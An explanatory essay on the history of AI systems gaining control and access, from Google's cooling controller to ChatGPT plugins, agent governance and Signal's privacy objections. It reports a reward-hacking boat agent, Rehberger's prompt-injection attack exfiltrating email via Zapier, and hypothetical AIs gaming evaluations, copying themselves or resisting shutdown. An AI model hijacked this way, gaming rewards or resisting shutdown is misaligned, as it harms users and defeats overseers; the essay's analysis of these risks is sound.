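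The car example involves a hijacked system, and the drone example involves an outside attack. Most of the examples were hypothetical at the time. The report recommended that developers learn from computer security and consider how people might misuse their work, and that governments study the technology before regulating it, but it did not call for a ban.

EFF went further in a 2018 white paper on military AI, advising armed forces to keep machine learning out of target selection, the firing of weapons and most command decisions. It supported using machine learning for logistics, equipment diagnosis and defence against hackers. One reason for its caution was that it considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving a score, too unpredictable for complex real-world use. In one experiment, a program trained this way to play a boat-racing game circled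 endlessly to collect bonus points and never finished the race. Google, meanwhile, was letting a learning system run part of its own infrastructure.

### Google's cooling system, from advice to control

The computers in data centres produce a great deal of heat. Pumps, fans, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) remove it, and engineers must adjust their settings as the weather and workload change. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) notes that an unreliable cooling policy can overheat equipment and cut off critical services.

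In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced software that recommended settings. DeepMind says it trained neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted how efficiently the centre would run under different settings. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could reject settings likely to break the centre's operating limits. Human operators decided whether to follow each recommendation.

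DeepMind reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling during tests at a live data centre, where staff switched the recommendations on and off. It also reported a 15% cut in overhead, the electricity a centre uses beyond what its computers need. That is a small share of a centre's total electricity, though it still saves a company of Google's size a lot of money. If a centre draws 112 units of electricity for every 100 its computers use, the overhead is 12 units, and cutting it by 15% saves 1.8 units, or about 1.6% of the total.

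Two years later Google let the software apply the settings itself. In the terms of the apartment block, it moved from stage two to stage three. Gamble and Gao say in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that the operators suggested the change. They had learned from the recommendations, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, told VentureBeat (*Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems*, 2018) that automation also allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind claimed in MIT Technology Review (*Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018) that, as far as the company knew, no autonomous industrial control system had operated at such a scale before.

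Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which apply at different points in a cycle that repeats every five minutes. Software in the cloud reads the sensors and predicts the effects of many possible combinations of settings. It discards any combination whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence, checks the rest against safety limits the operators have defined, and sends the most efficient one that passes to the data centre. A local control system there checks the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out.

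The data centre and the cloud software communicate constantly, and monitoring continues after each change. If the AI system breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid jolting the equipment. Operators can also leave AI control whenever they choose, and their commands override the AI system's. In either case, the ordinary rules that ran the cooling before take over again.

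The second check, like the temperature limit in the apartment block's basement controller, applies regardless of what the learning system produces. With the old controls as a backup, operators can switch the AI system off and the centre will keep cooling its computers, though less efficiently. Google would lose this advantage if it let the old controls decay or if its staff forgot how to use them.

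Gamble and Gao say that Google also deliberately kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have, giving up some savings for safety and reliability. Under direct control, the energy needed for a given amount of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it after nine months, an improvement they attribute to additional data. The system also surprised the operators by using winter weather to make the water colder than usual, which reduced the energy needed to cool the building. Because the limits were already in place, an unexpected action like this could save energy without putting the computers at risk.

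The 30% figure compares the system with the centres' own past performance, so other improvements to the equipment could account for part of it. The post does not report how often the automatic backup took over or how often operators intervened, the most useful facts for judging safety. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, recount similar complaints from critics of the 2016 result, who objected that the 40% claim lacked peer review and that others could not reproduce it.

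### Later tests of automatic cooling

Peer-reviewed work soon supported the general idea, with smaller savings. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) let a system with little prior knowledge regulate fans and water flow around the servers in a large data centre. After a few hours of cautious experiment, it could do so safely and more efficiently. Jadhav and Liu put the cost reduction at 17.9%. This was again a Google data centre, and the task differed from running the chillers and cooling towers. A 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, also cited by Jadhav and Liu, provides more independent support, having found energy savings of 14 to 21% in a working data centre.

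The most informative test took place outside data centres. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used an algorithm similar to Google's at a university and at a complex containing shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplied the buildings' control systems, so they were not independent either. But their comparison was much better than one with past performance. For three months at each site, the AI system and Trane's ordinary controller ran the cooling on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved least in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment was already running close to its maximum and there were few alternative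 settings to choose from.

Public evidence remains thin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane tests as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It also declines to count Google's cooling as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 studies of automatic control from their abstracts and found that 18 had tested their systems only in simulation, while five had reached physical equipment or a working facility. They add that researchers usually measure savings at a fixed workload, which ignores any extra computing people buy because it has become cheaper.

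Jadhav and Liu's own work suggests that some limits reduce energy savings only slightly. They built a computer model of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, and calculated how much energy better settings would save. The saving was 30.1% with no limit on how quickly the equipment could change, and 27.8% when changes had to be gradual, as real pumps need. They have not tried these settings on the machine, and its pumps had been moving almost three times as much water as safety required, which made large savings easy to find. Still, the result is a reason for engineers to calculate a restriction's effect before assuming that it ruins the economics.

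### From cooling plants to open-ended agents

Google's cooling system is a good counterexample to the claim that an AI must be either useless or uncontrollable. It was useful because it controlled real equipment, and operators could limit any damage because they knew what its outputs were. Anyone who wants to keep AI out of all industrial control has to explain why this system should have continued only to give advice. But an AI agent that can browse the web, send messages and spend money lacks several of the features that made the cooling system manageable.

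The cooling system reads measurements. Someone could tamper with a sensor, but a water temperature cannot contain a written request. A general-purpose agent reads web pages and messages that anyone may have written, which exposes it to prompt injection. Its actions are also harder to check. No simple comparison shows whether an email is a reasonable reply or discloses trade secrets, whereas a local controller can compare a pump speed with a maximum.

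Even in a cooling plant, writing down the limits was difficult. Luo and colleagues' system chose 12 settings at a time, subject to 59 limits on those settings and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. The software could guarantee that its settings stayed within the limits, but it could only predict the readings. Building managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation when they saw one, but they struggled to list every such situation in advance. Some of their rules conflicted so badly that they left no permitted action. Wiener's factory owner had the same trouble with one goal and one product. The owner of an AI agent with access to a mailbox and a bank account would have to anticipate everything the agent might do with them.

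Engineers can also often detect a poor decision before it does much damage, because energy use is easy to measure and the system receives new readings every five minutes. An agent that signs a contract or publishes a false accusation may cause harm that nobody notices for weeks, and switching it off won't undo the harm. Google also had an older system ready to take over, which not every owner will have.

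Schneier's argument about incentives suggests another difference between Google and a company that sells an agent to millions of people. A cooling failure would have overheated Google's own computers, so Google had a strong reason to pay for eight safeguards. The company selling the agent may lose little when it harms someone who never bought it. Google's caution is therefore weak evidence of how carefully such a company would set its agent's limits.

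Gamble and Gao intended to relax Google's limits as the technology matured, allowing a wider range of settings to save more energy. In a cooling plant, engineers can do this one degree at a time and restore the old limit if the servers get too warm.

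## 2021 to 2023: chatbots are connected to the web and to other software

Google's cooling system could only choose settings for pumps and chillers. In December 2021 OpenAI, which would release ChatGPT a year later, described a language model that could search the web, a far less predictable environment.

A language model working alone can draw only on its training data, which goes out of date, and it often makes up plausible claims to fill gaps. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce both problems by teaching OpenAI's GPT-3 model to use a simple text browser. At each step, software showed the model the question, a summary of its progress and part of a web page. The model had to reply with one of a few commands, such as running a search on Microsoft's Bing, following a link or quoting a passage, and the software ignored anything else. After at most 100 actions,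 the model wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

The team trained the model on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. They also used about 16,000 of people's comparisons of answers to train a second model, which picked the best of 64 attempts. People preferred the resulting answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on the forum Reddit 69% of the time. Readers could check an answer against its quotations, but Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made answers seem more authoritative, which could encourage people to trust wrong ones.

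They also considered how the model might alter the web. If it could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it did this once by chance and the answer scored well, training would reinforce the behavior, so nobody would have to teach it. They judged the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only search and follow existing links. For more capable models, they wanted developers to meet a higher burden of proof before allowing web access, even during training. They suggested using tripwires, the warning tests that Bostrom had discussed.

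This reasoning deals much less with what the model read than with what it could change. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a later survey of threats to AI agents, notes that WebGPT took in web pages without cleaning them and had no defence against text that hijacked its goal. The survey therefore rates WebGPT as more exposed to most attacks of this kind than a language model on its own. WebGPT had so little authority to act, however, that if hijacked it could do little worse than give a bad answer.

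### ChatGPT plugins

On 23 March 2023, four months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI introduced plugins, which let the chatbot use other software during a conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) lists the first partners, including the travel company Expedia, the grocery service Instacart, the restaurant booking service OpenTable, and Zapier, which links thousands of apps. Each partner wrote a description of what its software could do. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT received the description and determined when to call the software.

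OpenAI expected plugins to give users more up-to-date and better-supported answers and to let them book flights or order food. In a blog entry from the same day, *23rd March 2023*, the developer Willison (2023) welcomed ChatGPT's new potential as a general-purpose tool.

OpenAI limited the two plugins it ran itself. Its browser could fetch pages but not submit forms. Its code interpreter, which ran programs the model had written, worked in a sealed environment without internet access. The company conceded that this made the interpreter less useful, but called it the right initial trade-off.

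OpenAI also reported that testers acting as attackers had found that, without safeguards, plugins could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The company said it had used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, and it first released plugins to a small group of developers and paying subscribers. It published no figures on how well the restrictions worked, although its researchers had asked for a rising burden of proof 15 months earlier.

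The next day the computer scientist David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad (2023), pointed out that OpenAI had cut its code interpreter off from the internet so that AI-written programs would have no direct effects on the world, yet had offered the same model more than 50,000 actions in 5,000 apps through Zapier. In *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objected that Zapier could connect the model to all of a user's private information and accounts.

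Someone replied to Dalrymple that the model had no goals, so connecting it was dangerous only in the way a self-driving car is. A rejoinder in the thread was that a model without goals can still simulate a character who has them. This dispute hardly matters for prompt injection, because the attacker supplies the goal. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack in which instructions on a web page made ChatGPT read a user's email through the Zapier plugin and pass the contents on. The danger came from enabling Zapier alongside a plugin that reads web pages, though each worked as intended.

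The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was more concerned about the precedent. In *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, it argued that plugins directly contradicted the proposal to keep advanced AI in a box, and that other developers could attach less carefully trained models to the same plugins. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, its competitor Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier. The Center thought OpenAI had probably put pressure on Anthropic to do so.

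A week before the launch, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI act as people intend, also publicly asked whether it was wise to rush language models into every part of the economy. He called the technology immature and warned that many systems could fail together.

Defenders of plugins could answer that programmers were already connecting OpenAI's models to other software without any review by OpenAI. This is a fair reply to the claim that plugins created a new danger, but a weaker one to worries about scale. A programmer who builds such a connection has some idea of what it can do, while a subscriber who turns on a plugin may have none.

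### Tegmark's four rules

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, leads the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In an essay for TIME that April, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, condensed earlier safety advice into four things not to do with powerful AI:

- Don't teach it to write code, because this helps it to improve itself.
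- Don't connect it to the internet, because it should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API, an interface through which outsiders can build it into their own programs, because some of them will misuse it.
- Don't start an arms race, because competitors will put speed before safety.

Tegmark wrote that the industry had broken all of these rules and so had shown that it could not regulate itself. The developers did not pause together, and he believed that none of their leaders could pause alone. He thought these leaders meant well but could not resist commercial and geopolitical pressure.

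The rules were meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can follow. Tegmark argued that a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, and could harm people without hating them. He compared its likely effect on people to what people did to the West African black rhino, which they drove to extinction because they had other uses for its horns and habitat.

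Tegmark's description of the industry was largely accurate. Companies had trained models on code, sold access to them through APIs and linked them to the web. Whether they were in an arms race is more a matter of judgement, though Anthropic's quick response to plugins fits the description. However, the rules were for powerful AI, and a company could answer that earlier writers did not have in mind a chatbot that made elementary mistakes. Tegmark thought superintelligence might follow human-level AI in less than a year, which would leave little time to withdraw connections that businesses had built into their work.

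He justified the internet rule by what an AI system could learn online. Chalmers had likewise wanted designers to keep human texts out of his virtual world. Developers broke this part of the rule when they trained models on web pages, long before anyone gave a model a browser. Disconnecting ChatGPT in 2023 would have reduced what it could do, but its training data already included a great deal about manipulating people.

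The list also omits the benefits that would be lost under each rule. Tegmark accepted that superintelligence could end disease and poverty if its goals matched those of humanity, but weaker AI that writes code is useful too, and millions of people can benefit from it without anything like an intelligence explosion. A ban on all AI systems writing code is therefore hard to defend, while limiting their ability to change their own code would sacrifice much less.

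### Bengio on scope of action

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that nobody could show that the most advanced AI systems were safe from a loss of control. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he named four factors that governments could influence to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

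Bengio uses "access" to mean which people may work with powerful AI and under what oversight. On his website, he described this as limiting how many people and organisations have such systems. Misalignment is the gap between what an AI system does and what people intended. Raw intellectual power depends on the system's algorithms, computing resources and training data. Scope of actions is the system's ability to affect the world and cause harm despite society's defences, so it includes the authority and autonomy that owners grant it.

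The separation is useful because each factor can change independently. Bengio's example was AutoGPT, a program that let anyone make a language model pursue a goal over many steps. It greatly expanded the model's scope of action without making the model more intelligent, and it showed how easily someone could turn a system that answered questions into one that acted on the internet without human involvement.

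Limiting an AI system's scope of action can also reduce the harm if a criminal gets hold of it or its goals turn out to be wrong. Bengio compared setting an AI system's goals to writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow the contract's wording while defeating its purpose. People usually close such loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and he feared that with a very powerful system the first exploitation could do irreparable harm. A narrow scope makes it more likely that people survive the mistake and can correct it.

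Bengio's best-known illustration was a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. He raised the possibility that it might break into other computers and copy itself so that nobody could switch it off, or earn money by fraud or trading and pay people to do what it could not. He argued that safety requires strong guarantees that the AI couldn't do these things, which are hard to obtain for a superhuman AI.

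The example depends heavily on the system being "superhuman", since the systems of 2023 were far from having the necessary hacking skill. Few technologies could meet a demand for guarantees, either. Still, the example shows a limit to restraint that the other three factors help to explain. An owner can fix the scope of a weak system by choosing its permissions, but a sufficiently capable one might widen its own scope by breaking into other systems.

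Bengio asked for regulation, much more safety research and work on defences against rogue AI, and he wanted governments to ban powerful systems that were not convincingly safe. (In 2025 he went further and proposed building AI that explains and predicts but does not act.)

### When switching off costs too much

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety advised in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) against using AI wherever shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as in critical infrastructure. They imagined owners who suspect that they should stop a system but find it too costly, whereas Wiener had imagined an owner who does not know that he should stop his machine. They wanted high-risk uses to wait until somebody had conclusively demonstrated that they were safe.

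They told a story to show how the problem might develop. A company tests a new AI system thoroughly, and it passes because it has learned to behave well in tests. Users come to trust it, give it more power and supervise it less. Once it is so widely used that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, it starts to pursue its own goals and protects its hardware from being switched off. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, but a shutdown would be just as disruptive if the system had an ordinary fault rather than hidden goals.

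Suppose operators suspect a fault in an AI system. Let *p* be the probability that the system is faulty, *L* the loss if a faulty system keeps running, and *C* the shutdown cost. If they switch it off, they pay *C* whether or not it was faulty. If they leave it on, they lose *L* with probability *p*, so their expected loss is *p* × *L*. Operators who want to keep expected costs as low as possible will switch it off only when

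*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C* / *L* is therefore the highest probability of a fault that they will tolerate.

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a town's water company lets an AI system run its pumps, and a serious fault would cost $10 million. In the first year, experienced staff can take over by hand for $100,000, so the company should switch the system off if the probability of a fault is above 1%. Five years later, most of those staff have left. A shutdown would then mean hiring contractors and rationing water, at a cost of $2 million, so the threshold rises to 20%.

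An engineer then finds evidence of a 10% chance of a fault. The expected loss from leaving the system on is $1 million. The company would have switched it off in the first year, but now keeps it running.

| Situation | Shutdown cost (*C*) | Loss from a fault (*L*) | Highest tolerated probability (*C* / *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: staff can take over | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% |
| Year 5: staff have left | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
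| Year 5: the system also controls chemicals | $2 million | $200 million | 1% |
| Year 5: the same, with more people at risk | $2 million | $400 million | 0.5% |

Dependence does not raise the tolerated probability if *L* grows as fast as *C*. Suppose the company also lets the system control the chemicals added to the water. A fault could now poison people, so *L* rises to $200 million. The threshold returns to 1%, and the company would switch the system off at once if the probability of a fault were 10%. If *L* rises to $400 million, the operators should switch the system off at a lower probability than in the first year.

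The expected loss that operators tolerate still grows, because they leave the system running as long as *p* × *L* is below *C*, whatever the value of *L*. The company would accept an expected loss of up to $100,000 in the first year and up to $2 million five years later, even with the threshold back at 1%. If *C* ever exceeds *L*, the operators will not switch the system off even when they are certain it is faulty.

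In each of these cases, leaving the system on may be the best choice available that day. If the company made a mistake, it did so earlier, when it let its staff go. The argument is therefore more relevant to deciding whether to depend on a system than to deciding what to do in an emergency.

The formula leaves out several things. Operators have to estimate *p*, and they will underestimate it if the system hides its faults. They can often choose a middle option, such as letting the system give advice but not act on it. The company may also bear only part of the loss. If customers would suffer $8 million of the original $10 million, a company that counts only its own $2 million will tolerate a 5% probability in the first year instead of 1%. Schneier described the same externality in the market for cameras.

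Hendrycks and colleagues named critical infrastructure as an example of the places to avoid, but their reasoning depends on how disruptive it would be to shut an AI system down. A system in a power station could pass their test if people could easily do without it, and one that only handled a bank's paperwork could fail if they couldn't. Google's cooling system passes because the old controls take over automatically.

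But a fallback like Google's costs money. In the water company's fifth year, a standby crew that kept *C* at $100,000 would save $900,000 each time engineers put the probability of a $10 million fault at 10%. If that happened once in ten years, the crew would save an average of $90,000 a year, and a manager would find it hard to defend spending $150,000 a year on it. A company can become dependent through a series of such decisions without choosing to.

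### OpenAI's case for safeguards

In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI reached a different conclusion about the same problem in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They observed that nobody can shut down the electric grid or the global banking system without doing great damage, and that AI agents might become similarly hard to stop. They asked how likely this was and what the warning signs might be. Their main proposals were to make agents easier to interrupt and to hold people accountable for them. They did not call for keeping agents out of whole sectors.

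Shavit and colleagues began with what people would lose by not using AI agents. In their example, software that only classifies X-ray images makes a radiologist slightly more efficient, while an agent that also compiles reports and asks patients basic follow-up questions could leave the radiologist time for many more patients. They did not claim that such benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

To show how responsibility could be shared, they imagined a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds too late that it bought a plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company offering the agent could have required approval before purchases, the user could have refused to let it buy anything, and the airline could have required a person's consent. Because each party could blame the others for not preventing the harm, the researchers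 wanted agreed minimum duties and at least one accountable person or organisation for every harm.

They proposed seven practices. People should test whether an agent suits its task, restrict its actions or require approval for them, and set cautious defaults, such as not spending money unnecessarily. People should also be able to read a record of what the agent does, monitor the agent automatically, trace it to a responsible person and interrupt it at any time.

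Testing is harder than it may seem because small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors, will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Shavit and colleagues therefore thought approval was especially important for actions such as large irreversible payments, and said it might be prudent to bar agents from controlling weapons. They thus proposed some abstention, but only from particular actions.

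Their proposals on interruption answer the shutdown-cost argument most directly. An agent should prepare a fallback before it starts a task. For example, if someone stops it after it has sent two of five invitations to a meeting, a script should tell those two people that the meeting may not happen. The user should also be able to stop any other agents that the first agent has started, and no agent should be able to obstruct its own shutdown. These measures reduce *C* in the formula. They work better for scheduling meetings than for running waterworks, where the fallback must be able to supply a town.

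Shavit and colleagues said their proposed practices were insufficient even for the AI systems of the time and did not cover protecting agents from hijacking. They also said that an agent forbidden to take some action might persuade someone by email to take it instead. A second AI system that monitors an agent might double the running costs, and the same malicious text could hijack both systems.

They also explained how firms could lose the ability to fall back on human staff. A bank whose loan chatbots fail on 1% of applications needs only a few employees to handle those cases. If all the chatbots fail together, the employees suddenly face a hundred times as much work and lending stops. Concerned staff may struggle to justify keeping enough people for an event that has never happened, and in the longer term human skills may fade. Firms that fear falling behind competitors could adopt unreliable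 agents even if each would have preferred to wait. Voluntary safeguards look rather fragile on this account, which closely resembles the one in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

A further reason not to abstain is that gradual deployment reveals problems developers cannot foresee in a laboratory. It is better to find these problems with a few thousand users than with a hundred million. Parnas had likewise observed that large programs become reliable mostly through use. OpenAI said it was releasing plugins in stages to study their use and the safety problems that arose. Rehberger's attack on the Zapier plugin usefully exposed one such problem.

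But people learn from a gradual release only if they can still pull back when they find a problem. A limited launch can also lead competitors to rush, as OpenAI's may have led Anthropic to do, and good results with a weak system may be poor evidence of how a much stronger one will behave. The argument for gradual release is strongest when the early connections are easy to reverse, which the shutdown-cost argument also supports.

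### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and the best-known opponent of these warnings. His disagreement with Bengio was not mainly about when human-level AI would arrive. According to Bengio's testimony, LeCun also expected it within a few years to a couple of decades, and both men thought AI still lacked important aspects of reasoning.

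LeCun argued that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He said evolution gave that desire to humans and other social animals, and engineers need not build it into machines. He thought language models understood too little of the physical world, and planned too badly, to become dangerous in the way Tegmark and Bengio described. He compared writing safety rules for superhuman AI in 2023 to regulating jet airliners before anyone had invented the jet engine. He wanted engineers to build guardrails into the objectives of future systems and improve them step by step. He also warned that strict rules on research would protect a few large companies from open-source competitors.

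Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the claim about domination with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine told to fetch coffee cannot do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no inborn wish to survive. LeCun answered that designers can add safeguards to the objective. Bengio doubted that they could find all the missing safeguards in time, because each omission might do serious harm before they noticed it.

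Engineers have made many technologies safe by correcting them repeatedly, and LeCun expected them to do the same with AI. That method relies on failures being visible and small enough to survive, which is easier to ensure while a system can take only a narrow range of actions. His position is therefore a good argument against halting research, but a much weaker one for connecting AI systems widely before their guardrails have been shown to work.

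His view of language models also does not address two of the dangers. Even if a system has no ambitions and understands nothing, an attacker can still hijack it and a water company can still depend on it. The shutdown formula also does not include intelligence as a variable.

### What leading researchers asked for in 2024

In May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for their second AI safety summit, 25 researchers published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science*. Bengio was the first author, and his co-authors included Hinton, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had died that March. SciTechDaily reports that the researchers thought governments should take seriously the possibility that AI would surpass people in many critical fields within that decade or the next. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

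They asked governments to set up well-funded expert institutions that could act quickly. The US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration. They wanted risk assessments to be compulsory rather than voluntary. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system will not cause harm, as aviation companies already do. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed.

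The researchers wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, halt it in response to worrying capabilities, and require the systems to be secure against hackers working for a state. They also wanted governments to be ready to restrict the systems' autonomy in key societal roles until adequate protections existed.

This last proposal resembles the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, but it would restrict different systems. The *Science* proposal would limit the autonomy of exceptionally capable AI systems, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI out of places where people would depend on it too much to switch it off. Only their advice would therefore restrict a mediocre program that a town's water supply depended on, while a brilliant program that was easy to replace would be restricted only under the *Science* proposal.

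## 2024 and 2025: assistants ask for access to private data

On 20 May 2024, the day the *Science* proposals appeared, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature that would let people search a record of what they had seen on their computer. Recall was part of the Windows operating system, whereas a ChatGPT plugin was a separate service that a subscriber switched on. Because other programs run on Windows, Recall could read almost anything they displayed, even if their developers objected.

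Other companies moved in the same direction. In 2025 Perplexity and OpenAI released web browsers with assistants that could act inside accounts where the user had already logged in. Klosowski (2026) writes in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that Google and Apple have since added features to their operating systems that read the contents of apps, partly by analysing the screen. This access is useful because an assistant can get details from the user's messages, such as who is coming to dinner and who can't eat peanuts, so the user doesn't have to type them in.

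### Recall's record of the screen

According to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and stores it in a searchable database on the same computer. Someone who vaguely remembers a green coat from a website last week can search for it. But the database may also keep a message that its sender had set to disappear.

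In 2024 the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that attackers could extract information from this database, which Microsoft had not encrypted. Microsoft put Recall on hold that June, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Meredith Whittaker, president of the non-profit foundation behind the private messaging app Signal, criticized Recall in 404 Media's *Signal's President Meredith Whittaker on Backdoors and AI*. She called it a "plaintext honeypot", meaning an unprotected store valuable enough to attract thieves.

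Microsoft's revisions addressed much of this criticism. The company encrypted the database and kept the keys in a protected part of the computer. Neowin's *Windows 11 Recall will fail to capture Signal chats* reports that Microsoft also made Recall optional, required users to confirm their identity and began a gradual public release in April 2025.

Signal still had no proper way to keep its messages out of Recall. In May 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) announced a workaround for Windows 11. Signal would label its window as copy-protected, as film services do, so that any screenshot of it came out blank. This can also interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired sight, so Signal let users turn it off after a warning. Microsoft already excluded browsers' private windows from Recall by default, as jlund pointed out, so it could evidently exempt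 sensitive material when it chose to.

### Whittaker's argument from a concert booking

In March 2025 Whittaker spoke at SXSW, a technology and arts festival in Texas, about an agent that books a concert for its user and her friends. Jennings-Trace, in *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, writes that the agent would need the user's browser to find the concert, her credit card to pay, her calendar to choose an evening and her messages to tell her friends. Each of these is reasonable for the task, but together they give one program access to her money, plans and private conversations.

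Whittaker said that this looks like root permission, which lets a program read or change anything on a computer. She gave a similar example in July at a United Nations conference in Geneva, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025). There she explained that she was using "root" loosely, since not every agent technically has it. An operating system normally keeps apps apart, so Signal, for instance, cannot read the calendar. Her concern was that an agent working across several apps removes this separation. She compared this to breaking the barrier that protects the brain from whatever is in the blood.

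Signal uses end-to-end encryption, which means that the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it, so Signal's own servers cannot read it. But the recipient's phone has to display the message in plain form, and an assistant that reads the screen sees it too. Whittaker thought the assistant would almost certainly send the text to a company's server for processing. In January 2026 she concluded, in Bloomberg's *AI Agents ‘Perilous’ for Secure Apps Such as Signal, Whittaker Says*, that Signal's encryption "no longer matters" if an attacker only has to hijack an agent with this much access.

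That is an overstatement. Encryption has never protected messages from someone looking at an unlocked phone, and it still stops internet providers, governments and Signal itself from reading them in transit. The assistant mainly increases the number of people a single attack can reach. Without it, a spy would have to break into a million phones to read a million people's messages. If all those phones have the same assistant, one flaw in it may be enough, as with Schneier's connected locks.

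Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, who interviewed Whittaker in Geneva, asked whether she objected to agents themselves or to the way companies were building them. She said it was a matter of implementation. She also described agents as partly a marketing effort by companies that had spent heavily on AI and still lacked a profitable use for it. This may explain why companies were in a hurry, but agents could still be useful even if companies oversold them.

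### The remedies Whittaker asks for

In December 2025 Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice-president of strategy and global affairs, presented the argument at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hackers' conference in Germany. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, they described older operating systems as fairly neutral managers of a computer's resources. Operating systems with agents built in, they argued, start to pursue goals, and their developers have the final say over those goals. *Signal leaders warn agentic AI is an insecure, unreliable surveillance risk* (2026), a summary of their case, also stresses how long the access lasts. For example, a person who wanted one concert ticket might leave an agent connected to her messages for years.

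In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Whittaker applied the argument to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, had predicted that Copilot could soon do people's Christmas shopping by following the family group chat. Clubic's *La cheffe de Signal refuse de parler aux chatbots* reports that Whittaker replied that this would require much the same access as the concert booking and would amount to a kind of backdoor into Signal. Punto Informatico's *I chatbot non sono amici e gli agenti AI sono backdoor* reports that she expected such features to become unavoidable because Apple, Google and Microsoft would build them into their operating systems.

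Her main requests appear in the Geneva transcript and in Gadget Review's *AI Agents Bypass Every Privacy Setting on Your Phone*:

- Developers should be able to keep agents out of their apps altogether.
- Operating systems should let apps count as sensitive, and should block AI access to those apps by default.
- Companies should disclose what data their agents read and how they protect it.
- Some agents should be open to inspection by independent security researchers.
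- Before agents enter military operations or core government systems, engineers should formally verify some of their components, which means proving mathematically that these meet their specifications.

Parnas's objection to proofs applies to Whittaker's last request, because nobody can specify the right response to every possible email. But she asked for proofs of only some components, and the part of an agent that checks permissions follows much simpler rules.

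The developer's right to refuse access matters most to Signal, but it takes the decision away from the user. Whittaker observed that Spotify would not want an agent passing its data to other companies. Bloomberg mentions that Amazon, which is developing its own shopping agents, is suing Perplexity over an agent that shops for users. A general right to refuse would protect private messages, but it could also help a large shop block a competitor's assistant that its customers prefer. Limiting the right to private communication apps would meet most of Signal's needs with less of this risk.

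### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, the developer who welcomed ChatGPT's plugins in 2023, had coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that a stranger may have written, and it can send information out.

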